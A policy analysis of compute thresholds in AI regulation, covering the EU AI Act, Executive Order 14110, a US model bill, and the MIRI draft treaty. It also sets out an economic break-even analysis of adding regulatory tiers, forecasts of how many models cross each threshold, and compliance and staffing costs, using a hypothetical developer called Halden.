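California officials could not bring a very dangerous model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations under SB 53, or exempt a harmless one trained with 1.1 × 10^26. EU officials can correct both kinds of mistake without a third threshold, but only for models they know about, and developers of models below 10^25 operations have no duty to notify the Commission. The lower threshold helps because officials can request the technical documentation of a model that worries them. An open-source model may not have this documentation, but outsiders can examine the model itself.

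### Enforcement in 2026

The duties for new general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines for another year. During that year its AI Office, which supervises these models, held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, require access to a model for testing, order a provider to reduce risks, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The higher amount applies, so Halden could be fined up to €15 million, around a fifth of its revenue, while a company with €50 billion in turnover could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

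The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55, so the two levels already affect what officials ask. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in the EU, describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative. In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a spokesman said the European Commission could restrict or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Companies that build products on a general-purpose model can also complain to the Commission if they believe the model's provider has broken the rules.

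Most providers of the most advanced models have signed a voluntary code of practice and use it to show they comply. The code doesn't give them the legal presumption of compliance that an official European technical standard would, and by October 2026 the Commission had not asked for such a standard for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament.

The EU amended the act in 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI, but left the 10^25 presumption unchanged. The amendment postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use in recruitment, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU AI Act News* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown. Those rules apply to particular uses of AI, regardless of training compute. The Commission can change the 10^25 figure without a new act, but in April 2026 it had not committed to doing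 so, even though experts and some governments had asked for an update (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

### Executive Order 14110 and its parallel thresholds

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, introduced the first compute threshold to take legal effect, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. The order set thresholds of 10^26 operations for models in general, 10^23 operations for biological models and 10^20 operations per second for computing clusters.

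All three thresholds triggered reports to the federal government. A company above either model threshold had to report its training plans, its safety test results, and how it protected the model's parameters from theft. A company with a large enough cluster had to report the cluster's location and total computing power. The order did not require a permit at any of the thresholds.

The order's three thresholds were parallel because each was a single trigger for a different kind of object, and crossing one did not add to the duties at another. Under the order, a small gene-sequence model had reporting duties while Tern had none. In the EU, a model with more compute never starts with fewer duties than a smaller model of the same kind.

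The cluster threshold measured capacity rather than use. A cluster of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips has a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second, fast enough to perform 10^26 operations in less than twelve days. Its owner would have had to report it even if it was used only to answer customers' questions. Halden's 16,000 chips were well below the threshold, but at half their peak speed they could perform 10^26 operations in about 146 days. Halden would then have had to report the model but not the cluster.

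Reports on clusters can still help with enforcement. If officials know how fast a cluster is and how long it has been running, they can work out the most computation a developer could have done on it and compare this with the training runs the developer has declared. But a cluster is hard to define. The order counted machines in a single data centre, joined by fast networking, so a developer that spread its training over several sites could have stayed below the threshold at each one. The order also did not say which number format to use when measuring a cluster's speed. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so the same cluster could be above or below the threshold depending on the format.

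### Why a biological threshold is hard to apply

The order's lower biological threshold made sense because small specialised models can be dangerous, as MegaSyn showed. The EU's general-purpose rules have no equivalent. The European Commission says these rules exclude models that can only forecast weather or play chess, and the same reasoning would exclude most models that work only with gene sequences. The Commission could not designate such a model either, because it can designate only general-purpose models.

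It is hard to say which models count as biological. The order used the word "primarily", which suggests a share of more than half, but the share depends on how the training data is counted. Suppose Halden trains a model on 600 billion letters of DNA and 400 billion tokens of scientific text. If each letter is one token, DNA makes up 60% of the training data. If Halden groups the letters in sixes, the same DNA becomes 100 billion tokens, or 20% of the total, and the model is no longer primarily biological by this measure.

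A test based on the share of biological data also misses large models trained on mixed data. If Halden trained a model with 10^25 operations and spent 30% of them on gene sequences, the biological part would come to 3 × 10^24, thirty times the order's biological threshold. Neither model threshold would have covered it, because most of its training was on other data and its total was below 10^26. A rule could avoid this by counting only the operations spent on biological data. Developers would then have to record their computation by type of data, and regulators would still have to decide whether protein structures, laboratory measurements and research papers about genes count as biological data.

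A domain-specific threshold is also harder to verify than a general one. A cloud company's bill can show roughly how many operations a customer used, but not what the customer trained on. An inspector would need to see the data or reliable records of it, so this kind of threshold loses one of the main advantages of counting compute. Testing the finished model would help a little. A model that predicts gene sequences well has presumably learned from some, but its performance reveals little about their share of the training data.

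### Permission at the higher threshold

In 2024, the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, published a model bill called the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. It proposed nested tiers like the EU's, but with stricter duties in the top tier. Developers whose training compute passed the lower threshold would have to register with a new federal agency and test their models on benchmarks (standard sets of tasks). Developers who passed the higher threshold would need a permit.

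In the EU, a provider that notifies the Commission can keep training and selling its model unless officials intervene. Under a permit system, the developer has to wait for approval, so a slow or understaffed agency holds up the developer rather than just the scrutiny, as it would in the EU. That is a strong reason to require permits for only a few models and to set lighter duties for the tier below. The lower tier could also help the agency decide who needs a permit. If a registered model did much better on the benchmarks than others with similar compute, the agency would have a warning that the model was more capable than its compute alone suggested.

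### Ceilings in treaty proposals

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, found that they generally set lower thresholds than national laws do. One of the most detailed proposals is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival. It contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China, though Scher and colleagues concede that there is not yet the political will for it.

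The treaty would forbid any new training run above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need the coalition's approval, and inspectors would monitor them. Smaller runs would need neither approval nor monitoring. Tern's training run was 36 times the upper limit.

Existing models could stay in use, so a developer might get around the treaty's limits by training an old model further. The draft therefore sets a separate ceiling of 10^23 operations on further training, including for models that predate the treaty. Halden could keep selling Tern, but a single run of further training could add no more than about 0.3% to Tern's original training compute.

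Scher and colleagues chose low figures because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they think a ceiling that is too high could be disastrous. They describe their numbers as guesses that need further study, and they accept that the treaty would give up some beneficial AI. At the prices Heim and Koessler used, a run at the ceiling costs about $700,000 in chip time and one at the lower threshold only about $7,000, so a university laboratory would need international approval for quite modest experiments.

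The band between 10^22 and 10^24 matters mainly because it makes the ceiling enforceable. If inspectors looked only at runs above 10^24, they would arrive after the violation. With monitoring from 10^22, they could be watching a run by the time it had used a hundredth of the forbidden amount, and could stop it if it went beyond what the coalition had approved. Running a large job without approval would also break the treaty in itself, so inspectors would not have to prove how much compute the developer meant to use.

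Monitoring this band would also let inspectors see how developers train their models. Better methods can make a model more capable without more computation, so the treaty would ban some research as well as large training runs. Monitored runs could use only techniques on an approved list. If inspectors found a new technique, it would be evidence of forbidden research, even if the run was far below the ceiling.

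To enforce these rules, inspectors need to know where the chips are. The draft would require any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. Running at half its peak speed, a 16-chip cluster would need about four years to reach 10^24 operations, so a developer would struggle to carry out a banned run on a single unmonitored cluster. But the same cluster would reach 10^22, the threshold for approval, in about 15 days. The cluster limit is therefore much better at preventing banned runs than unapproved ones, and for runs just above 10^22 the coalition would have to rely more on developers' honesty, whistleblowers and intelligence. Someone could also combine several small clusters, so the draft's definition of a cluster covers chips that work together over a network as well as chips in the same place.

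*A Narrow Path*, a plan that the campaign group ControlAI published in 2024, also combines a ceiling with licensing below it. It would reserve the most powerful permitted research for an international laboratory by setting a lower ceiling for companies. This would allow some research that a uniform ban would stop, but other countries would have to trust the laboratory and the governments that control it.

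### The thresholds compared

In the table, "visibility" means that officials or the public receive information, and "assessment" means that the developer must also examine the model for risks.

| Regime | Threshold | What it triggers | Type of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | 10^23 (indicative) | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | Visibility |
| | 10^25 (presumption) | Notice, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Assessment |
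| Executive Order 14110, revoked in 2025 | 10^26 for models in general | Reports on training, security and test results | Visibility |
| | 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequences | The same reports | Visibility |
| | 10^20 operations per second for clusters | Report on location and computing power | Visibility |
| Responsible Advanced AI Act, 2024 model bill | Lower compute tier | Registration and benchmark tests | Visibility and assessment |
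| | Higher compute tier | Permit | Permission |
| MIRI draft treaty, 2025 | More than 16 H100s' worth of computing power in a cluster | Move to a monitored facility | Visibility |
| | 10^22 | Approval, monitoring, approved techniques only | Permission |
| | 10^23 for further training of existing models | Ban | Prohibition |
| | 10^24 for new models | Ban | Prohibition |
| *A Narrow Path*, 2024 proposal | Below the ceiling | Licence | Permission |
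| | Ceiling | Ban, with an exception for an international laboratory | Prohibition |

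## When is a second threshold worth adding?

A second threshold is worth adding when the harm its duties prevent outweighs the burden they impose and regulators have no better way to decide which models those duties should cover. Testing what a model can do is often a better way, because it measures the model itself, whereas a second compute threshold reuses the same rough measurement as the first. Extra thresholds are therefore most useful for duties that must apply before a model can be tested, such as security during training, and for duties light enough to impose on models that are probably harmless.

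### The argument for a single threshold

Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is a rough measure and should serve only as a first filter. It should trigger fairly light duties that regulators can later lift, while burdensome or lasting duties should depend on tests of the model's capabilities. A company that crossed the compute threshold would have to notify the regulator and test what its model can do. The results would largely determine which safeguards the model needs.

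Suppose a law follows this plan with a threshold at 10^25 operations. Halden notifies the regulator about Tern and tests it. The tests show that Tern is poor at both biology and hacking, so Halden has little more to do. A rival's model, trained with only 2 × 10^25 operations, is very good at breaking into computer networks, so the rival must restrict access to it. If the law had instead required access restrictions above a second threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, they would have applied to Tern but not to the more dangerous model.

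Regulators in other fields also use a simple number to decide where to look more closely. Heim and Koessler point out that the US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and only then carries out a thorough ecological risk assessment. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks they pose.

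Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written soon after the veto of SB 1047, argues that testing every model regardless of compute would mean thousands of expensive tests on models that foreseeably pose no serious danger, and that many start-ups could not afford this. The article recommends testing every model above one threshold, imposing restrictions only on the basis of the results, and raising the threshold if the next generation proves safe. It also observes that leading models tend to arrive in waves, with similar capabilities and training compute. If so, a second threshold that separates models within the same wave would add little.

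Additional thresholds also make the law less certain. The European Commission accepts compute estimates with an error of up to 30%, so a developer whose estimate is between 70% and 130% of a threshold cannot be sure which side its model is on. If thresholds are a factor of ten apart, these uncertain ranges cover about 27% of the compute scale, measured logarithmically. With two thresholds per factor of ten, they cover about 54%.

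Many thresholds would also suggest more precision than compute can provide. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pretraining can raise performance as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would. With such improvements, Tern might perform like a model trained with between 1.8 × 10^26 and 7.2 × 10^26 operations. A law with thresholds at 3 × 10^25, 10^26 and 3 × 10^26 would put Tern in the lowest tier, though it might perform like a model in either of the higher tiers. Heim and Koessler still expect a model trained with vastly more compute to stay ahead, since some of these improvements work better on larger models. This favors a few widely spaced thresholds over many close together.

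Capability tests also have serious faults. Showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability is much harder than showing that it has one, and small changes in the wording of a question can change the result. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* adds that testing for help with biological weapons requires rare expertise and sensitive information. A developer may also improve its model after the test. A law that lifts duties whenever a model passes will therefore sometimes lift them by mistake. A second compute threshold would do little to correct those mistakes because it would give the regulator no new information about the model, so a regulator who distrusts a result would do better to order another test.

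### Duties that cannot wait for a test

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* suggests that governments could set several thresholds, each with measures suited to the degree or nature of the risk. A separate threshold for biological models addresses the nature of the risk, and heavier duties for larger models address its degree. The article lists how much compute should trigger which duty as a question for further research.

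Heim and Koessler argue that, other things being equal, stricter duties should start at a higher threshold, because a strict duty wastes more money than a light one when it is imposed on a harmless model. This is hard to do with a single threshold when the duties differ greatly in cost. Suppose that notifying the regulator takes Halden a few days' work, while protecting Tern against professional spies costs $20 million. A threshold low enough for notification is probably too low for the security duty.

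Capability tests would usually solve this problem, but they come too late for security during training. Tern takes about 53 days to train, and a thief who copied its parameters on day 50 would have a nearly finished model before Halden had run its final tests. Halden could test unfinished versions, but if one proved dangerous on day 30, Halden would have little time to rebuild its security. The law therefore has to rely on the compute Halden plans to use.

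Heim and Koessler accept that compute can justify precautions of this kind, as long as the developer may relax them once it has shown the model is safe enough. They are also more willing to let compute determine the required measures when the threshold is so high that it affects only a few rich companies. Their example is a rule requiring the largest providers of computing power to check who their customers are.

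A law could therefore require notification and testing above 10^25 operations, and also require strong security from the first day of training above 10^26. Halden could train Tern with ordinary security but would need much better protection for Tern 2. If tests showed that Tern had a dangerous ability, a separate rule based on capabilities could still require Halden to protect the model. The EU instead requires both testing and security above 10^25. Using separate thresholds would save money for developers whose models fall between them, but a thief might steal one of those models before anyone realised it was dangerous.

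### A cheap tier below the main threshold

Legislators could also add a threshold below the main one. Heim and Koessler divide models into three groups by their position relative to the frontier, and give a reason for covering each group. Their compute ranges are from 2024, and the frontier has moved since.

| Group | Training compute in 2024 | Reason to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Below the frontier | 10^24 to 10^25 | Provides a margin of safety, at the risk of burdening many harmless models |
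| At the frontier | 10^25 to 10^26 | Lets governments check developers' claims that their models are not dangerous |
| Above the frontier | 10^26 to 10^27 | Catches new abilities that are hard to predict |

Heim and Koessler present these groups as options for placing one threshold, but the reasons for choosing each group call for different amounts of work. A government that wants a margin of safety may only need to know that a model exists, whereas checking a developer's claims requires tests. A law could therefore require notification for models below the frontier and testing for models at or above it.

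Developers keep finding ways to improve models they have already trained. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could allow for this by setting the threshold lower by roughly a factor of ten. If legislators wanted to test models as capable as those that now take 10^26 operations, they would set the threshold at 10^25. With a single threshold, every developer with a model between 10^25 and 10^26 would have the full duties immediately. With two, Halden could register Tern at 10^25 and test it only if Halden later improved it substantially.

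This works less well for open models. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that other people can train an open model further, and suggests a lower threshold for at least some duties on such models. If Halden published Tern's parameters, someone else might make the improvement, and Halden might never hear of it. Registration alone would then be of little use, so Halden should test Tern before publishing it.

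A lower tier can also help regulators judge whether the main threshold is in the right place. Suppose developers must report a few standard test scores for models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. If those models start scoring as well as models above 10^26, the regulator will know the main threshold has become too high. But it must have enough staff to read the reports and the power to act on them, which the European Commission has and California's officials lack.

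### What economists have found about tiers

Economists have studied tiers mainly as a way to spare small firms from rules designed for large ones. Part of the cost of complying with a rule is usually fixed. A small firm has to read the same regulations as a large one, with less revenue to cover the expense. *Reducing the Regulatory Burden* (Bickerdyke and Lattimore, 1997), a staff paper for Australia's Industry Commission, cites a study of what it cost employers to collect income tax from wages. The smallest firms spent about 0.64% of their turnover on it, while those with turnover of A$20 million or more spent 0.01%.

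Bradford's *Does Size Matter?* uses a simple model to show how fixed costs can justify exempting small firms. If a rule's benefits grow with a firm's size but part of its cost is fixed, the rule costs more than it achieves for firms below a certain size. Suppose a rule costs each firm $100,000 plus $2 per unit of output, and prevents $7 of harm per unit. Before the fixed cost, the net benefit is $5 per unit, so the rule is worth applying only to firms that make more than 20,000 units.

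A lighter rule that costs $10,000 plus $1 per unit and prevents $3 of harm per unit would be worthwhile above 5,000 units, so adding it would extend regulation to smaller firms. It would also change where the heavier rule should start. At 25,000 units, the heavier rule has a net benefit of $25,000, but the lighter one has a net benefit of $40,000. The heavier rule is better only above 30,000 units. Similarly, legislators who add a light tier below an existing AI threshold should also consider raising that threshold, because the light tier may have a greater net benefit for some models just above it.

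Brock and Evans (1985) show in *The Economics of Regulatory Tiering* that when compliance costs larger firms proportionally less, tiered rules can sometimes make some people better off than uniform rules would, without making anyone worse off. Their model assumes that the government taxes harmful activity, that collecting the tax is costly for both the firm and the government, and that firms differ in their access to a scarce resource such as managerial ability.

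The assumption about compliance costs probably holds for AI, since a developer that uses ten times as much compute doesn't need a safety plan ten times as long. The other assumptions fit less well. AI laws mostly impose duties rather than taxes, and nobody knows what tax would reflect a small chance of catastrophe. Kaplow (2017) points out in *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* that Brock and Evans also assume the government can observe each firm's type. An AI regulator would struggle to observe how efficiently a developer turns compute into capability.

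Kaplow makes the more realistic assumption that the regulator can see how much a firm produces but not how productive it is. Each unit of output causes a known amount of harm, which regulation reduces but does not eliminate. Compliance has a fixed cost and a cost per unit, and firms that produce no more than a certain limit are exempt. When the limit is neither very high nor very low, the most productive firms exceed it and comply, the least productive stay below it anyway, and a group in between produces exactly the limit to avoid regulation.

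Kaplow shows that society can benefit when a firm cuts output to escape a rule. Suppose a regulated factory makes 100 units that each cause $2 of harm, or $200 in total. To become exempt, it cuts production to 60 units, but each unit now causes more harm because the factory no longer follows the rule. If each unit causes $3 of harm, the total falls to $180, but if each causes $4, it rises to $240.

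A factory that is only just willing to make this change earns the same profit either way, because what it saves on compliance equals what it loses in sales. The only effect on society is therefore the change in harm. Kaplow concludes from this that higher compliance costs do not necessarily justify a more generous exemption. In some cases the best policy is no exemption at all, however expensive compliance is.

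Legislators should be careful about applying Kaplow's result to AI. In Kaplow's model, a firm that produces less also causes less harm, as long as its methods stay the same. But an AI developer that uses less compute to stay below a threshold may compensate with better methods and train a model that is just as dangerous. The harm from an AI model also doesn't grow in proportion to the compute used to train it. Kaplow's result is still a useful warning against exempting smaller models from a duty just because it is expensive.

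None of these models counts the value of what a regulator learns from a tier. They compare rules whose benefits are already known, whereas a light tier for AI would exist largely to find out which AI models are dangerous, so in this respect they probably undervalue it. They also make placing a threshold look easier than it would be in practice. Bickerdyke and Lattimore advise governments to ask whether they have the data to justify tiers, and whether the benefits would survive a mistake in setting the thresholds. They conclude that, in most cases, regulatory reform should apply to businesses of every size. Douglas and Land Pejoska, in *Regulation and small business*, an article on the Australian Treasury's website, are more favourable to tiers, but warn that tiers can discourage firms from growing.

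### A break-even condition

An extra tier has its own costs. Bradford (2004) argues that when a rule costs more than it achieves for some firms, exempting them is worthwhile only if the saving also covers the cost of defining the exemption, enforcing it, and dealing with firms that try to exploit it. The same reasoning can be used to test whether a light tier is worth adding below an existing threshold.

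Let N be the number of additional models that the tier would cover each year. Let h be the expected harm that the light duties would avoid per model, and c the cost of those duties per model, including the regulator's time. Let F be the fixed annual cost of running the tier, such as writing guidance and maintaining a register. The benefit is Nh and the total cost is Nc + F, so the tier is worth adding if

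N(h − c) > F.

Dividing by N gives the smallest benefit per model that would justify the tier:

h > c + F/N.

If h is smaller than c, the tier loses money on every model, so covering more models increases the loss. Even if h is greater than c, the tier may still lose money overall because it covers too few models to recover its fixed cost.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the tier would cover 40 models a year, its light duties would cost $200,000 per model, and running it would cost a fixed $6 million a year. The fixed cost comes to $150,000 per model, so the duties must reduce expected harm by at least $350,000 per model. If the tier covered only 10 models, they would have to reduce it by at least $800,000 per model.

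These sums may be easier to judge as probabilities. Suppose the harm is a single incident causing $1 billion in damage, the figure in California's definition of catastrophic risk. To avoid $350,000 of expected harm, the duties must reduce the chance of such an incident by 0.035 percentage points per model, or about 1 in 2,900. If light duties would prevent one in ten of these incidents, each model must have at least a 1 in 290 chance of causing one for the tier to be worthwhile. That seems high for an ordinary model well below the frontier, but less so for one that nearly matches the leading models.

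### When the harm is uncertain

Nobody knows h with any confidence. Suppose regulators think there is a 90% chance that models in the tier are nearly harmless, so the duties avoid only $50,000 of harm per model. They see a 10% chance that the models are much more dangerous than they appear, so the duties avoid $5 million of harm per model. The other figures stay the same.

| Case | Harm avoided per model | Net result per year |
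|---|---|---|
| Nearly harmless (90%) | $50,000 | Loss of $12 million |
| Much more dangerous (10%) | $5 million | Gain of $186 million |
| Average, weighted by probability | $545,000 | Gain of $7.8 million |

The tier is worth adding on average, even though it will probably waste money. This result depends heavily on the assumed 10% chance of the dangerous case. The tier breaks even at about 6%, so regulators who put the chance at 5% and 7% would reach opposite decisions. Nobody has the evidence to settle a difference that small, so reasonable people could disagree about the tier even if they agreed about everything else.

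The tier looks better if the government can learn from it. Suppose that one year of reports would show which case is true, and that legislators would then abolish the tier if it was unnecessary or keep it for five years if it was needed. The government would lose $12 million in the harmless case and gain $930 million in the dangerous one, so the tier would be worth trying if the chance of the dangerous case was more than about 1.3%. A clause that ended the tier automatically unless legislators renewed it would help, since governments don't always repeal rules that are no longer useful.

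However, a single year might not be enough. If a typical model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, a year without one among 40 models provides almost no evidence about the risk. The regulator would have to learn from test results and minor incidents, so it would learn very little about h from a tier that collected only names and compute totals.

Regulators can also learn a good deal without a lower tier. The largest models usually develop new abilities first, and a single threshold with testing duties already covers them. If those models cannot help to make a biological weapon, smaller ones trained by similar methods probably can't either. A lower tier mainly adds information about exceptions, such as a smaller model that matches the largest ones through a much more efficient method. Its value as an early warning therefore depends on how often developers below the main threshold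 find such methods before the leading developers do.

### Why each further tier adds less

Even if a second threshold passes the break-even test, a third is less likely to, because the second has already removed most of the mismatch between duties and risk. A simple model gives an estimate of how quickly the benefit shrinks.

Suppose every model has an ideal level of duty, which rises steadily with the logarithm of its training compute. With one threshold, every covered model has the same duties, which are too heavy for the smallest and too light for the largest. Suppose this mismatch costs society $20 million a year in wasted effort and avoidable harm, the cost of each mismatch grows with the square of its size, and models are spread evenly along the logarithmic scale. Dividing the range into n equal tiers then reduces the total cost to 1/n² of the original.

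| Number of thresholds | Remaining cost of mismatch per year | Saving from the last threshold added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 million | Not applicable |
| 2 | $5 million | $15 million |
| 3 | $2.2 million | $2.8 million |
| 4 | $1.3 million | $1 million |

If each extra tier costs $6 million a year to run, the second threshold is clearly worthwhile and the third is not. The second is worthwhile if the original mismatch costs more than $8 million a year, but the third would be worthwhile only if it cost more than $43 million.

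These estimated savings are probably too high, because two models with the same training compute can pose very different risks, and no number of compute thresholds can separate them. If half of the original $20 million came from such differences, thresholds could reduce only the remaining $10 million. The second threshold would save $7.5 million, barely more than it costs to run, and the third would save $1.4 million. Capability tests could reduce the half that thresholds cannot, which again supports Heim and Koessler's plan of filtering by compute once and then testing.

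The assumption that models are evenly spaced is also unrealistic. If leading models arrive in waves, as Transformer describes, a threshold in the gap between two waves would capture most of the benefit, and few developers would be close enough to it to dispute which side they were on. Another threshold within a wave would separate similar models.

Adding more tiers at lower levels of compute usually covers more models, but each is less likely to be dangerous, so the duties can cost more than the harm they avoid. Suppose that a third tier would cover another 150 models, with duties that still cost $200,000 per model but avoid only $100,000 of harm. The duties would cost $15 million a year more than the harm they avoid, and running the tier would cost another $6 million. Legislators could cut the cost by requiring only a one-page notification, but that would also prevent less harm.

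A threshold for a different kind of risk is an exception to this pattern. A separate threshold for biological models, for instance, covers small specialised models that a general threshold misses, so its value doesn't shrink just because the law already has two general tiers. It still has to pass the break-even test with its own figures, including the cost of checking training data.

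## What does each design cost regulators and developers to run?

The cost of a design depends mainly on how many models it covers and how much it requires for each. One forecast is that about 165 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and that about half of them will also exceed 10^26. If so, light duties from 10^25 and heavy duties from 10^26 would cost only a little more than heavy duties from 10^26 alone, and much less than heavy duties from 10^25. There are few estimates of the actual cost per model. The EU unit that supervises the most advanced models has only about 40 people.

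### How many models pass each line

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, started from the total supply of computing power. They assumed that the computation used for AI grows about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of estimates of 3.4 and 6.3. They assigned 40% of it to training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for instance, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of all training compute. They then drew models at random until they had used up the compute for each size range, and ran the simulation 1,000 times with varying assumptions.

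One of those assumptions is the share of a year's training compute that goes into the largest run. At 50%, there is enough compute for only two models of that size, compared with twenty at 5%. Kumar and Manning allowed for any share in between, which helps explain why their ranges are so wide. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% ranges in brackets.

| Year | Total above 10^25 by year's end | Total above 10^26 by year's end | New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest |
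|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

The last column shows a relative threshold, which moves with the largest training run to date. A regulator might reset it every three months. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that the largest known run used about 5 × 10^26 operations, so a threshold at a tenth of that would now be about 5 × 10^25. Tern would fall below it and Tern 2 above it.

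The relative count is much steadier, but the table makes the difference look bigger than it is because it gives running totals for the two fixed thresholds and only each year's new models for the relative one. Subtracting the 2027 median from the 2028 median gives about 48 new models above 10^25 in 2028, compared with 15 under the relative threshold. The yearly figure matters more for duties at release, such as publishing a report, and the running total matters more for duties that last as long as the model does.

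Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020–2023, and every actual count fell within their 90% ranges. The test is limited because they had also used data from those years to build the model. They warn that the forecast isn't a count of regulated models. Some of the models will never reach the EU or US market, and the method leaves out models that other companies have modified. The method also relies on a database of notable models, so it probably misses some obscure ones.

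Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used the same database but started from trends in investment and the number of models released. Its median projection for models above 10^26 is about 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by the start of 2028 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The first figure is close to Kumar and Manning's, but the second is near the top of their range. Epoch AI expects about 60 models by 2030 if investment stalls and more than 500 if it booms. Regulators can therefore plan on growth, but can't tell whether they will supervise dozens of models or hundreds.

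Actual counts are less complete than the forecasts because few developers publish their compute. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models above 10^25, about halfway between Kumar and Manning's figures for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025. It could not rule out that another 22 models were also above 10^25. In April 2026 Bertuzzi reported that tens more would probably pass 10^25 within months, which also fits the forecast. Growth above 10^26 may be slower than forecast. Crowell & Moring counted only a handful of such models in 2026, whereas Kumar and Manning expected at least 12 by the end of the year.

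The 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the models. A company can reuse much of its safety framework from one model to the next, so compliance costs should grow more slowly than the number of models.

### What compliance costs a developer

There seems to be no official cost estimate for the EU's final rules on general-purpose models. The code of practice says only that assessing and reducing systemic risk "merits significant investment of time and resources", as *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* points out.

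The closest substitute is The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), which estimated the cost of an earlier draft by the European Parliament. The non-profit chose this draft because it was the strictest version under negotiation. The analysis assumed that a developer would need five extra staff for three months to evaluate a model trained with 10^24 operations, and a third more time for each tenfold increase in compute. It used San Francisco salaries, which The Future Society considered conservative.

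| Training compute | Internal evaluation | External evaluation | Documentation and quality management | Total | Share of investment in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €363,000 | €101,000 | €360,000 | €824,000 | 1.3% |
| 10^25 | €483,000 | €138,000 | €360,000 | €981,000 | 0.4% |
| 10^26 | €644,000 | €410,000 | €360,000 | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

Training compute increases a hundredfold from the first row to the last, but the cost of compliance rises by only about 70%. If that is roughly right, the same duties are a much greater burden on a small model than on a large one, which supports lighter duties at the lower level. The 70% figure is partly an assumption, though, because The Future Society decided how much longer it would take to evaluate a larger model.

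The percentages look small because the investment includes the full price of the chips, which a developer can reuse for later models. For a model at 10^25 operations, The Future Society puts the total investment at €234 million, including €41 million for staff. At Heim and Koessler's rate, renting the chips would cost about $7 million. With rented chips and the same staff, compliance would be about 2% of the total instead of 0.4%. That is still modest, but a bill of about €1 million for Tern would be more than 1% of Halden's annual revenue.

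The Future Society wanted stricter rules and used these figures to argue for them. The figures also leave out some duties in the final act, such as reporting incidents and protecting a model against theft, and good security could easily cost more than everything in the table.

Some published estimates are higher, but most measure other costs. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites one estimate of up to €400,000 for some types of AI system and another of up to 17% of a system's total cost. Germany's Federal Statistical Office estimated about $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year for a "high-risk" system, but that category doesn't depend on training compute, so we can infer little from the estimate about the cost of crossing a threshold.

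No public estimate appears to exist of what the laws in California, New York or Illinois cost each company. The basic duties are probably cheap to meet, since a developer already knows most of what it has to publish. The cost of Illinois's audit, the only one of its kind, is harder to estimate.

### Who checks the work

The EU's AI Office had more than 140 staff in 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to a European Commission reply reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave a slightly lower figure for the unit that evaluates models. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that another 38 people would begin monitoring AI companies. But in October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), citing the New York Times, still put the safety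 unit at about 40 people and described staff and budget limits as an obstacle to enforcement.

If the unit had 40 people, each would have about two of the 77 models above 10^25 FLOP that Kumar and Manning forecast for the end of 2026. By the end of 2028 each would have about four, and the unit would need around 86 people to keep the 2026 ratio. Eight think tanks have asked for 160 people by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech news item.

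Officials could not repeat developers' evaluations for every model. Under The Future Society's assumptions, the internal evaluation of a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would take one person about 20 months. Repeating this for 48 new models in 2028 would take 80 people a year. The AI Office will have to choose which models to examine closely and rely on what developers send it for the rest.

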